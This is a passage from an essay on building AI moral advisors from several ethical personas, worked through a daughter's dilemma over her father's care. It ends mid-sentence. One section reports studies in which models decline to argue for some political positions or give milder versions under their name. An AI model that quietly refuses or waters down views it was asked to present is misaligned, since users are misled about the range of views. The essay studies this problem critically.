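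Most people would exclude a view that recommends serious harm, as Giubilini and Savulescu's filters against killing and stealing would do. But perspectives disagree about which actions are harmful. A harm filter written by either the Catholic bioethicist or the consequentialist in the first ADEPT debate would exclude the other's view. The bioethicist treated moving a ventilator to another patient as direct intentional killing, and the consequentialist replied that refusing to move it would sacrifice about 80 years of healthy life for "a merely formal distinction".

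Filtering individual pieces of advice is safer than filtering whole traditions. No persona should tell the daughter to lock her father in at night or to carry on until she collapses. Some cases are less clear, such as when a family expects daughters and daughters-in-law, but never sons, to do this work. If the daughter has a brother, a persona that simply repeats this expectation may harm her, but one that leaves it out can't help her understand why her aunts are angry. The advisor could describe the expectation, add that many people in the same culture reject it, and decline to base a recommendation on it.

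Scholarly standing means that a view has texts, critics and defenders. It is easy to check, and it excludes newly invented doctrines. However, universities have studied some moralities far more than others, and an oral tradition may have few texts. *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (2025) similarly criticises research on trust in AI for coming mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

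Perspectives that pass these tests can still be redundant, so it also helps to check whether each candidate would add a fact or reason that the daughter would not otherwise see. The duty-based and Confucian perspectives both pass, since their reasons depend on different facts even where both favour the live-in carer. A second Kantian perspective would probably fail. If the advisor later counts votes or averages scores, a near-duplicate would also give its side extra weight.

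### Disagreement inside a tradition

Christian Today's *In many countries, people see others as morally good*, a report on the same Pew survey, says that Christians were often among the most likely to object to the behaviours in question, but that their views varied substantially between countries. A persona called "the Christian" would have to either ignore that variation or leave out the views of most Christians.

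Zohny avoided part of this problem by making his Catholic bioethicist follow official Church documents, including the encyclical *Evangelium Vitae*. This gives the persona fixed content that anyone can check. The persona then represents what the Church teaches, which may differ from what Catholics believe, and its label should make this clear. Official teaching may also leave a question open. The Catechism tells grown children to support their parents in old age, materially and morally, as far as they can, and a Catholic could accept this and still choose A, B or C.

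Secular theories have the same difficulty. Zohny's deontologist is a strict Kantian who holds that the most binding duties outweigh consequences. A follower of Ross, also a deontologist, could let the daughter break her promise if keeping it meant another broken hip. A user who chose "the deontologist" from a menu would not know that she had also chosen the strict Kantian view over Ross's.

When followers of a perspective disagree, a designer can split it in two or have one persona report the disagreement. Splitting makes sense when the two camps would tell the daughter to do different things for different reasons, as the Kantian and the follower of Ross might. One persona is enough when the camps share most of their reasoning. For example, a Confucian persona could tell her that some Confucians see a care home as a failure of filial duty, while others accept one if the child keeps visiting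 and stays in charge of the care.

### Who may speak for a tradition

Zohny wrote his personas' files from the literature, and nobody elected the personas to represent a tradition. He recommends that ethicists review personas for faithfulness, as they would review a paper. His care ethicist persona, for example, cited two studies inaccurately to support its claims. Scholars are well placed to catch such mistakes, but they may not belong to the tradition they study. A specialist in classical Chinese texts may know little about what a family in Taipei now expects of a daughter.

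In some religions, clergy have an authority that scholars lack. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, by Zheng, Law and colleagues, describes an AI "priest" hosted by Catholic.com that lost its clerical title within two days of launch, after a public backlash. In Catholicism a man becomes a priest by ordination, so software can't become one by stating doctrine accurately. A name such as "answers from Catholic documents" would have implied much less authority. The Vatican has warned against putting artefacts in the place of God, and Pope Leo XIV has warned against relying on an AI oracle, so some clergy may refuse to take part in any AI moral advisor project.

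Their refusal won't necessarily keep believers away. Millions of people already use chatbots that pose as spiritual guides or even gods, and some confess to them. Zheng and colleagues surveyed 695 Americans in two preregistered studies and found that the more religious people were, the more open they were to moral advice from AI. The main explanation in their statistical model was that religious people seek moral guidance from many sources, and a smaller one was that they see AI as having more moral authority. The studies are correlational, and the sample provides little evidence about religions other than Christianity because it included 400 Christians but only eight Muslims, seven Hindus and six Buddhists. Even so, if a designer drops a religion because its leaders object, its members may turn to a chatbot that no one has checked.

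Clergy can also evaluate an advisor without giving it their religious authority. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, asked 187 people, including a panel of scholars and clergy, to rate answers to dilemmas from a New York Times ethics column. Usefulness ratings did not differ significantly between GPT-4's advice and the columnist's. But these ratings don't measure whether a persona represents its tradition accurately, because advice can be useful and still misrepresent the tradition.

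Lay adherents, including those who do hands-on work such as washing and lifting, know how people live a tradition, but it is hard to find enough of them. *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* draws on 157 people from 25 African countries, about six per country. All had a professional or educational interest in AI, and most had links to workshops in Namibia or Ghana. The study helps correct for research on Western samples, but its sample is too narrow to support a persona called "the African view".

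A language model is no substitute for such people. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* that models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of non-Western ones. The human answers used for comparison came from 90,802 people in 48 countries, according to PsyPost.

An elected panel, or one chosen by lot as in a citizens' assembly, would give adherents a formal say. The Habermas Machine, which Zohny discusses as an example of AI mediation, might help. It drafts a group statement from what each member has written, then revises it in response to their criticisms, and people rated its statements as fairer and better than those of human mediators. Twenty carers from Confucian families could use something similar to write their own persona. But a tool designed to find common ground could obscure the disagreements that the daughter needs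 to hear about. A vote also carries no authority in a church whose bishops decide doctrine. The simplest solution is for clergy or scholars to approve statements about what a tradition teaches and for adherents to approve statements about how people practise it, with the two labelled separately.

### Trust across cultures

A company that chose the perspectives users trust most might drop the utilitarian one first. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) summarises a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, in which participants generally trusted human moral advisors more than AI ones, particularly when the advice was utilitarian rather than deontological. Dropping the utilitarian perspective would remove the one most likely to address how many years of care the house would pay for.

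Participants still moved their own judgments towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological. Low trust therefore does little to protect users from a badly chosen list of perspectives. If the only persona the daughter reads is a strict Kantian who tells her to keep her word, she may well lean towards keeping it, even if she doubts that a machine should advise her at all.

An average over 12 countries can also hide differences between them. In an earlier comparison summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, participants in India trusted the abilities of human experts more, while those in OECD countries trusted the abilities of AI more, although neither group showed much preference for advice from one over the other. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that design choices that build trust in some populations may undermine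 it in others. A virtual Confucius with a face and a beard might reassure one user and offend another, so whoever approves the persona's words should also approve its appearance.

### A selection procedure with a record

1. Write down who will use the advisor and for what kind of decision.
2. List the people affected. Add theories and traditions until new candidates stop producing new facts or reasons, and try the list on several dilemmas so that it doesn't fit only one family.
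3. For each tradition, name the version, the texts behind it and the people who checked it. If no adherent or scholar will check it, leave it out for now, because a name without faithful content is mere tokenism.
4. Give legal and medical facts to every persona.
5. Where membership is in dispute, run the advisor many times with and without the candidate, and change one member at a time.
6. Record every exclusion with its ground, the best objection to it and what would reopen the question. Publish the record.

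For the daughter's question, part of an invented record might look like this:

| Candidate | Decision | Ground | Best objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confucian ethics | Include | Starts from her role as a daughter, which no other candidate does | Reviewers disagree about care homes, so the persona must report both views |
| Live-in carer | Include | Raises the carer's hours, pay and own family | She is hypothetical until the family hires someone |
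| Catholic teaching | Include on request | Adds few new reasons on this question | A Catholic user may not know that she has to ask |
| Ethical egoism (she should do whatever is best for herself) | Exclude | Care ethics already raises her health | Some carers need to hear that they may put themselves first |
| Duty of daughters but not sons | Exclude as a separate voice | Puts the burden on her because of her sex | Her relatives may hold this view, so other personas should mention it |

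If she asks the advisor why nobody on the list told her to put herself first, it can show her the row on egoism, including the objection.

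## Building perspectives that are distinct and faithful

Suppose the designer has chosen six perspectives for the daughter's question: consequentialist, Kantian, care-ethical and Confucian, plus those of the father and the live-in carer. The designer then needs a method for producing answers from each one. The quickest methods take a minute and the most laborious involve training a model, but the extra work doesn't always produce better answers.

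### Asking one model for a list

The builder can write a single prompt that asks for six perspectives with reasons. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) measured how well this works. It used 2,000 social situations, each with a reference list of perspectives, and scored how well a model's reply covered the list, from 0 to 100. An instruction to give several views raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, only from 21.0 to 27.3. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 with the instruction.

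Chatbots already tend to present several perspectives in one answer because of how developers train them. A base model only learns to continue text. Developers then train it to give answers that people prefer, a step called alignment. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared Llama 2 before and after alignment on 434 contested yes-or-no questions, with five answers to each. The aligned model's answers to the same question were more alike, with an average word overlap of 0.36, against 0.17 for the base model. But the base model mostly answered yes or no, while the aligned model mostly presented both sides in one reply. Lake and colleagues also found that the content lost after alignment was mostly unhelpful. Part of the change is due to length, since the average answer grew from 37 words to 412.

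Llama 2 is an old model, but *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) also found that models answering surveys in assigned roles gave much less varied answers than real people did. So asking an aligned model the daughter's question six times will probably produce six versions of the same balanced reply. Asking for all six views in one prompt at least produces a list of different ones, but the model writes the sixth with the first five already in its context, and may give the Confucian whatever point the others haven't made.

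### Personas with a written specification

Giving each persona its own prompt lets the builder say much more about it, as Zohny did in ADEPT's persona files. In a file for the Confucian persona, the builder might tell it to start from the daughter's role, supply passages from the *Analects*, describe the disagreement over care homes, and forbid it to settle the matter by adding up well-being. The builder then sends all six personas the same facts and collects their answers before any of them sees another's.

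Adding detail to personas can make them less distinct. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) measured the average distance between personas in a model's internal representation. When the researchers added a decision-making style to age, gender and education, the distance in one small base model fell from 3.84 to 3.24, and the effect was strongest in models trained to follow instructions. Length alone made little difference. These were demographic personas rather than moral ones, but the result is a reason to fill the file with questions that followers of a tradition would ask about this father, and to leave out the invented biography of a sage.

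Giving a model a persona can also make it fabricate more. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) compared answers written with and without a persona, using four language models as graders. All four rated the persona answers higher for expert depth but lower for avoiding fabrication. The persona answers also followed instructions less well. A Confucian persona may therefore sound more learned while inventing a saying of Confucius. The builder can reduce this risk by letting the persona quote only from the supplied passages and having ordinary software check each quotation against them.

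### Separate models for separate communities

All of these personas still run on one model. Modular Pluralism, a 2024 system by Shangbin Feng and colleagues, gave each community its own model and used another model to merge the community models' answers. In the version Fu and colleagues tested, the community models were copies of Mistral-7B tuned on six collections of text, and Qwen3-14B wrote the combined answer.

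This design builds the differences into the models, so they don't depend on an instruction that a model may only partly follow. But it requires running several models for each question, and the merging model can erase their differences. The design scored 39.2 on the coverage test, the same as GPT-5.4 with a single prompt. That is respectable for such small models, but a builder with access to a strong model would need a reason other than coverage to train six more. One good reason would be having a collection of texts by Confucian families about caring for parents, if the strong model had learned about Confucius mainly from textbooks.

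### Training a model to cover more views

Fu and colleagues trained single models to give several perspectives without being asked. Their method, OP-GRPO, works as follows.

1. Start from ValuePrism, a dataset of social situations with perspectives that a ChatGPT model wrote and people assessed. Of the 31,028 situations they processed, more than half contained at least one near-duplicate perspective. They removed duplicates and added new perspectives where fewer than five remained.
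2. Train a second, smaller model to judge whether two sentences express the same perspective.
3. Match each perspective in a reply to the reference list. A pair counts only if each is the other's closest match and they are similar enough. Nothing can be matched twice, so three sentences about the promise can't earn credit three times.
4. Give the reply a reward R = a × (matched references ÷ all references) + b × (distinct perspectives ÷ all perspectives in the reply) + a format bonus. The first term can add up to 1.5, the second up to 0.3 and the bonus up to 0.2.
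5. Have the model write a group of replies to each question. Training makes replies that beat the group's average more likely and the rest less likely.

Suppose the reference list for the daughter's question has five perspectives. The model offers four, and three of them match perspectives on the list, so coverage is 3/5. Distinctness is 3/4 because two of the four make the same point about the promise. If a is 1.5 and b is 0.3 (the real scheme raises the reward in steps), the reply earns 0.9 + 0.225 + 0.2 = 1.325 out of a maximum of 2.

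The training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 21.0 to 47.2, well above GPT-5.4's. Without the small reward for distinctness, a 3-billion-parameter model learned to write longer and longer replies to match more references, and the share of distinct perspectives on the easiest questions fell from 97.7% to 91.4%.

The trained model lost its lead over GPT-5.4 on a separate benchmark of social and political questions, scoring 0.428 to GPT-5.4's 0.441. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from learning the style of one dataset. Fu and colleagues also call the references "human", although a machine wrote most of them. A reply that mentioned the live-in carer's own ageing parents would earn nothing for coverage unless the machine had included them in the references. The method teaches a model to give a wide range of views in a line or two each, which is better suited to laying out options than to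 mentoring.

### Sorting a case among theories

Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, built a classifier, which reads a dilemma and estimates which ethical theory best explains the decision and reasoning in it. A language model first gives the case three scores that add up to 1:

α + β + γ = 1

where α stands for consequentialism, β for virtue ethics and γ for deontology. If the daughter wrote mostly about her promise, her account might get 0.25, 0.15 and 0.60. The classifier then uses these scores, the text and details such as how severe the consequences are to choose among 15 subtheories, five under each heading. Confucian ethics and care ethics both come under virtue ethics.

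The benchmark has 450 cases, 30 for each subtheory. Most came from online forums, and the language model DeepSeek wrote more where the forums supplied too few. The classifier picked the right subtheory 88.89% of the time, compared with 85.56% without the three theory scores and 77.78% with only the text. All the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/90, which suggests a test set of 90 cases, or about six per subtheory. If so, the theory scores added three correct answers.

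A builder could check a Confucian persona by running its replies through the classifier to see whether they are labeled Confucian. But the classifier had the most trouble telling Aristotelian, Confucian and Stoic ethics apart, so it could miss a badly built Confucian persona's likely drift toward the other two. Its theory scores also come from DeepSeek, so it would partly measure whether the persona matches DeepSeek's version of Confucianism.

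### Generating and filtering arguments

In *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (Yaacov, 2025), the basic unit is the argument rather than the voice. Yaacov describes a system that would go through these steps:

1. Draw a "moral map" of who is affected and what is at stake.
2. Generate arguments from many perspectives and discard any that fall below a moral threshold, such as those that would justify discrimination against a religious minority.
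3. Look for a way out of the conflict: integration, which satisfies every claim; compromise, which satisfies each in part; or compensation, which sets one claim aside and fully makes up for it.
4. Ask factual questions along the way and add the answers to the map.
5. If nothing resolves the conflict, expand the map as far as possible and weigh the arguments that remain.

For the daughter, integration might be a night carer whom the family can afford without selling the house. A compromise might be for her father to spend a week in a care home each month so that she can rest. If she moved him there permanently, she could try to compensate by visiting every day, though a Kantian would deny that visits fully make up for a broken promise. Yaacov adds that a defeated claim can still leave an obligation, so if she chooses the home, she may owe her father an explanation or an apology.

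The third step is the most useful, because a panel that only comments on A, B and C may never mention the night carer. The second step is harder to reconcile with faithfulness. Yaacov's example of a position below the threshold is refusing to sacrifice one person to save a million, even though deontology can support it. A faithful strict Kantian persona might defend that refusal, but the filter would prevent it. Breaking traditions into arguments also removes their context, so "care for him with reverence, because you are his child" can become "respect his dignity", which anybody might say. Yaacov offers the scheme as a conceptual sketch and has not built it.

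### Why six personas are not six opinions

All six personas run on one model, so they share its mistakes. If the model underestimates how much a night carer costs, all six will reason from the same wrong figure. A persona's instructions change which considerations it puts first, but they don't correct the model's mistakes about dementia care or property law. If all six advise against A, the daughter may feel that six separate advisors have agreed, even though they could all be repeating one error.

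Statisticians have a formula for how much information such a group carries. Let n be the number of voices and r the average correlation between their errors. The group is worth

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent voices. It comes from the variance of an average. If every error has variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, the average of n errors has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, and n_eff is the number of independent errors whose average would vary just as much. With r = 0 the six voices are worth six, and with r = 1 they are worth one. With r = 0.6 they are worth 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.6) = 1.5. Recruiting more of them barely helps, because n_eff can never exceed 1/r, which here is about 1.7.

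The 0.6 figure is only illustrative, but several teams have measured r for language models that label or judge material with known answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 human annotators. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models pick the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping, and *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested panels on reasoning problems. The last column of the table applies the formula to six voices, using each study's correlation.

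| Panel | Source | Measured r | Worth of six such voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompt styles each | Hossain and colleagues | 0.21 | 2.9 |
| 21 judge configurations | *SynthAVE* | 0.36 | 2.1 |
| Nine models from seven families | Kohli | 0.39 | 2.0 |
| Models from different families | *LLMs as a Jury* | 0.47 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.6 |
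| One model, sampled repeatedly | *LLMs as a Jury* | 0.68 | 1.4 |

Six personas on one model most resemble the last row, except that each has a different prompt. That difference may not help much, because in the main test by Hossain and colleagues, judges with different prompt styles shared errors just as strongly as judges with the same style. However, those prompts changed only how a model recorded its judgment, whereas a persona's file is supposed to change its reasons. The personas' verdicts may therefore be less correlated than 0.68, but their factual mistakes could easily be that correlated.

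Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model from Google and a Qwen model from Alibaba had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models also tend to share more of their errors. Hossain and colleagues did increase independence by mixing strong and weak models. Adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the panel's worth from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel was less accurate on that test. Its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for three leading models alone.

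*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula is exact for ordinary averages only when all the voices' errors have the same variance. A larger problem is that moral questions have no agreed answers, so nobody can say which verdicts are errors. A builder can still measure r on facts by asking each persona the same 200 questions about falls, dementia and house sales and comparing their mistakes.

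Agreement is still some evidence. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, though independent judges of the same quality would have been right almost always. The separate perspectives are also still useful, because one of them may give the daughter a reason she hadn't considered, even if the same model produced all six. But it would be a mistake to tell her "all six perspectives agree" as if that settled the facts.

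### Views that a model won't argue for

A model can exclude a view without the record a designer could leave, either by declining to argue for it or by producing something milder under its name. *POW* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2025) looked for such gaps in politics. It gave 27 models eight extreme roles, such as "Economic Left-Wing Authoritarian", and had them write an essay in each role on each of the 62 statements in the Political Compass Test, which places people on an economic axis and a social one. Another model rated how far each essay agreed with its statement. The eight resulting positions for each model outlined the area of the compass it would cover, its "Overton window".

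The areas ranged from 0.3% of the space for Claude 2.1 to 67.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and only eight of the 27 models covered more than half. Most models would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions on the left or right, or for free-market economics combined with social liberalism. They went further towards the economic left and social liberalism, which is also where most of them stood without an assigned role. Newer models have tended to have wider windows. Meta's grew from 1.7% for Llama 2 to 50.6% for Llama 4, and GPT-5-mini, one of the newest models in the study, reached 62.5%.

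The study used one wording per role and mostly one essay per statement, so other prompts might have drawn out more. Its results also don't show whether a model was refusing or arguing badly, and none of the statements was about the daughter's problem. Still, some families believe a daughter should obey her father's decisions, which is close to the kind of position that models avoided. A persona meant to explain this view might write, "Many families find it helpful to listen to their elders." That sentence is inoffensive, but it won't help her understand why her aunts are furious.

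A builder can find such gaps by asking each persona for the strongest case for a belief its adherents hold, then having someone rate how firmly the answer argues for it. If the answers keep moderating the view, a different model may do better. If none does, the advisor can quote adherents directly or tell the user that it can't present this view properly.

### Tokenism and how to test for it

Tokenism means including a perspective in name while giving it no faithful content or no influence on the answer. Suppose the Confucian entry reads, "Confucian ethics values family and respect for elders, so consider your father's feelings." The advisor could omit this sentence without loss, even though nothing in it is false. Three tests can detect this kind of tokenism.

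**A builder can test whether a voice contributes by removing it and checking whether the answer changes.** *LLMs as a Jury* did this with a panel of four models on a mathematics competition. Dropping Claude or Kimi lowered the panel's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.50, while dropping Qwen or DeepSeek raised it to 0.77. Moral advice has no such score, so the builder has to compare the answers directly. In a map, that means counting lost reasons and options as well as any change in the overall advice. Wording also varies from run to run, so the builder should first run the full set of voices several times to see how much the answer changes when none is removed. If two voices are nearly identical, removing either one may change little because the other gives the same reasons, so it helps to remove them together as well. The test also needs more than one dilemma, since removing a Catholic persona might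 change nothing on the care home question but change the answer to a question about withdrawing treatment.

**Adherents can check whether a persona reflects their view.** A blind comparison works better than asking for their approval, since people may approve of anything polite about their tradition. Confucian readers could see the persona's answer next to one by a person who holds the view, and try to tell which is which. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a similar "ideological Turing test" for people who claim to understand their opponents. Adding a third answer, written by the Aristotelian persona with a few Confucian terms, would show whether readers are responding to the reasoning or only to the vocabulary. A quicker check can come first. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) used 360 statements to test whether a model held a utilitarian, deontological,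 virtue-based or deferential persona. For example, a utilitarian should disagree that one must follow moral rules even when this does more harm. Adherents need only review the personas that pass this check, but their review still matters because those personas may have learned only the slogans.

**Each persona's advice should be specific to the case.** The builder can test this by changing one fact that should matter to the perspective and checking whether the advice changes. Names and details prove little, because a model can insert "your father" into any advice. A release from the promise, for example, should change the Kantian persona's advice far more than the Confucian persona's. If the daughter could spend every afternoon with her father at the home, the Confucian persona's advice should become more favourable to the home, while the Kantian persona's should still address the promise.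 If the Confucian persona just repeats that family is important after both changes, the builder should rewrite its file or remove it from the list.

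## Setting weights and scoring the options

Even six well-built personas will give the daughter conflicting answers. To combine them arithmetically, an advisor needs a score for each option from each perspective and a weight for each perspective. An advisor that only lays out the options still needs rough weights, because it has to choose which perspective to present first and how much space to give each one.

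In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) call the scores choiceworthiness and the weights credences. A credence is the probability that a theory is correct, so nobody can assign one to a person such as the father or the live-in carer. A designer can instead include their claims in the facts scored under each theory.

### Whose credences they are

MacAskill and colleagues mean the credences of the person deciding, here the daughter. That fits a decision about her own father and her own promise. She will find it hard to state her credences, because few people have ever estimated how likely Kant's moral theory is to be right. If she can set the weights with sliders, she can also keep moving them until the advisor recommends what she already wanted. MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether to use the credences she has or the ones she ought to have given the evidence, and the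 two could differ a good deal in someone who has just started reading about utilitarianism.

An assistant could instead work out a user's weights from conversation. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) gives the example of Sally, who prefers a holiday in Malaga to one in Lanzarote because it has a smaller carbon footprint. Her assistant reminds her that she has always insisted on good-value hotels, which favours Lanzarote. She replies that she will hardly be in the hotel this time, and the assistant learns that her weights depend on the situation. This takes less effort from the user than setting a slider, although an assistant that keeps citing her past choices may push her towards repeating them.

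Weights can also come from philosophers' opinions. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, support for consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics was 32%, 31% and 37%. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, 2023) cites these shares to justify giving the three theories equal weight. Philosophers know the objections to each theory better than most people do, but the share of experts who accept a theory is not the probability that it is correct. The three categories also leave no place for Confucian ethics, which would get a weight of zero or be counted as virtue ethics.

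Setting weights by public opinion makes more sense for a machine that acts on everyone's behalf. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a firefighting robot and defines credence as the extent to which a society supports a theory. The daughter isn't acting for society, and she has no obvious reason to give her promise less weight because most of her neighbours would.

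The developer therefore has to set a default. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) lets the stakeholders who must approve a system before its release, such as owners, regulators or the people it affects, choose the theories. They may rank the theories, with ties allowed, instead of giving them numerical weights. Regulators could inspect a single published ranking more easily than millions of private ones. But in a strict ranking, a lower theory matters only when the theories above it rate the options equally. If the developer put consequentialism first, the daughter's promise might never affect the answer.

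For a private decision, the best source of weights is the user's own credence in each ethical perspective, with equal weights shown to her as a starting point. Whether she can state her credences accurately enough depends on how much the answer changes when the weights change.

### Four rules and three answers

Suppose each perspective scores the daughter's options from 0 to 10, and the second column shows her credence in each perspective. All the numbers are invented.

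| Perspective | Credence | A: care by the daughter | B: care home | C: live-in carer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 0.40 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Duty-based | 0.35 | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| Confucian | 0.25 | 8 | 0 | 7 |

Write c_i for the credence in theory i and CW_i(a) for the choiceworthiness of option a according to it. The simplest rule is to follow the theory with the highest credence:

choose the option with the highest CW_f(a), where f is the theory with the largest c_i.

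Consequentialism has the largest weight, 0.40, so the answer is the care home. The daughter thinks there is a 60% chance that the correct theory is one that ranks the care home last, but this doesn't affect the answer.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about the weather. It multiplies each score by the credence in the theory behind it and adds up the results:

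EC(a) = Σ c_i × CW_i(a)

The weighted total for C, the live-in carer, is 0.40 × 7 + 0.35 × 6 + 0.25 × 7 = 6.65, compared with 5.95 for A and 3.95 for B. C has the highest total even though no theory ranks it first.

Variance normalisation first divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation σ_i, a measure of how widely they spread:

V(a) = Σ c_i × CW_i(a) / σ_i

The standard deviations here are 2.94, 3.30 and 3.56, so the division changes little and C wins again.

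The Borda rule, named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician, discards the scores and keeps only each theory's order of preference:

Borda(a) = Σ c_i × (number of options that theory i ranks below a)

With three options, the one a theory ranks first gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none. Takeshita and colleagues also subtract from each option's score the number of options ranked above it, which gives the same order when there are no ties.

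| Rule | A | B | C | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite theory | 2 | 9 | 7 | B |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 5.95 | 3.95 | 6.65 | C |
| Variance normalisation | 1.79 | 1.33 | 2.08 | C |
| Borda | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | A |

The same opinions can favour any of the three options, depending on the rule. Borda favours A because it treats every step in a ranking as equally large. It counts the Confucian perspective's slight preference for A over C (8 to 7) and the consequentialist's strong preference for C over A (7 to 2) as one step each.

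MacAskill and colleagues choose among the rules based on the information the theories provide. They use expected choiceworthiness by default, Borda for ordinal theories, which only rank options, and variance normalisation for theories that measure how much better one option is than another but share no common scale. Takeshita and colleagues regard deontology as typically ordinal. If a duty-based persona gives A a 9, that score may therefore be more precise than its theory supports.

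MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Why maximize expected choice-worthiness?*, argue against following the favourite theory. They hold that a decision should reflect both how probable each theory is and how much is at stake according to that theory. Which theory is the favourite also depends on how finely someone divides the theories. If the daughter splits her 0.40 equally between two versions of consequentialism that agree about her father, the duty-based theory becomes her favourite and the recommendation moves from B to A, even though her opinions about the three options have not changed.

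Her credences do not need to be very precise under expected choiceworthiness. If she keeps the other two theories in the same proportion to each other, C scores highest for any credence in consequentialism between about 30% and 74%. Below that range A scores highest, and above it B does. An advisor could tell her this range and ask whether her credence is clearly outside it. MacAskill and colleagues likewise say that their argument does not depend on exact credences.

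### Comparing scores between theories

The result is more sensitive to the scores than to the credences. Multiplying the duty-based scores by ten, to 90, 10 and 60, raises expected choiceworthiness to 34.30 for A and 25.55 for C, which puts A first. Any multiplier above about 1.67 would also put A first. The recommendation about where the father should live could therefore change just because the duty-based persona marked out of 20 while the others marked out of 10.

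Whether the change of answer is a mistake depends on what the larger numbers mean. On an interval scale, like Celsius or Fahrenheit, only the ratios between differences are meaningful. Replacing every score CW with k × CW + c, for any positive k and any c, leaves the theory unchanged. If the duty-based scores are of this kind, 90, 10 and 60 mean the same as 9, 1 and 6, and the recommendation should not have changed. But if the larger numbers mean that a broken promise matters ten times as much as the first version of the theory held, perhaps the recommendation should change.

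*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) describes the same problem in training software to act on several moral theories. Adding up their rewards is straightforward once the theories share a scale, but it is often unclear how to create one.

Variance normalisation gives every theory's scores the same spread. Multiplying the duty-based scores by ten also multiplies their standard deviation by ten, so the two cancel and C wins again, by 2.08 to 1.79. This is the right outcome if the larger numbers were only a change of units, but if more really is at stake under the theory, normalising has erased its main claim. Szabo and colleagues object to normalisation for this reason. The prohibition on torture in international law allows no exceptions, even to prevent a catastrophe, and they argue that a difference that large cannot simply be normalised away.

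Normalisation is also weak because the spread of a theory's scores depends on which options are listed. Suppose the daughter adds a fourth option, taking her father abroad for an unproven treatment that he has agreed to. The consequentialist gives it −20, and the other two theories each give it 5. No rule would recommend this option, but adding it raises the consequentialist's standard deviation from 2.94 to 11.54. That reduces the theory's influence over the other three options, and the recommendation moves from C to A. In principle, a designer could measure the spread over a broad set of typical decisions. Takeshita and colleagues wanted to do this but found it hard to choose a set, so they used only the options at hand.

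Borda has a similar fault. If the daughter finds a second live-in carer whom every perspective considers slightly worse than the first, the first carer beats one more option in every ranking, and C overtakes A by 2.00 to 1.80. An advisor that adds options she has missed can therefore change which of the original options wins.

*Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson) raises a deeper objection to rules that avoid comparing theories. In some cases, a person who follows their favourite theory makes a series of choices that, according to every theory they have any credence in, has lower expected moral value than the opposite choices. Gustafsson extends the objection to Borda and variance normalisation.

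The favourite theory can run into the trouble whenever credences change between decisions, as they might for someone who keeps talking to her mentors. On Monday the daughter leans slightly towards duty and takes a step that scores +1 on the duty-based theory and −3 on consequentialism. By Friday she leans slightly the other way and takes a step with the scores reversed. The total is −2 on both theories, whereas taking neither step would have scored 0. Under a rule that weighed the −3 against the +1, she would have taken neither step, but such a rule would have needed a common scale for the two theories.

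None of the four rules solves the problem of comparing scores across theories. Expected choiceworthiness requires comparable scores, variance normalisation assumes a way to make them comparable, and the other two rules discard the information to be compared. A designer can at least have every persona score the options against the same anchors. For instance, 0 could mean abandoning the father and 10 the best care anyone could hope to give him. Scores with shared anchors look comparable but may not be, so the advisor should also recalculate with each theory's scores doubled and halved, and tell the user if the recommendation changes.

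### When an unlikely theory decides everything

Fanaticism occurs when a theory that someone barely believes controls the decision because it assigns enormous stakes. Szabo and colleagues describe a firefighting robot that must choose between two burning rooms. The right room contains a collapsed person. The left room is behind a closed door, and there is a 50% chance that its four residents are still at home. The robot's designers give it a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian theory, which scores the left room at −1 and the right at −2, and 0.01 in a theory of absolute duty, which scores them at −10,000 and −1,000. Weighting these scores by credence gives an expected choiceworthiness of −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right, which only the theory with 1% of the credence favors.

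The daughter could run into this too. If she gave 1% credence to a view on which selling a parent's home scored −10,000, that view alone would lower the live-in carer option's score by 100 points.

Szabo and colleagues turned this worry into a definition. A rule is k-fanatical if, whatever theories and options someone starts with, it is possible to add theories with a total credence of at most k that then dictate the final ranking. They proved that expected choiceworthiness is fanatical for every k, however small. They also tested two replacements:

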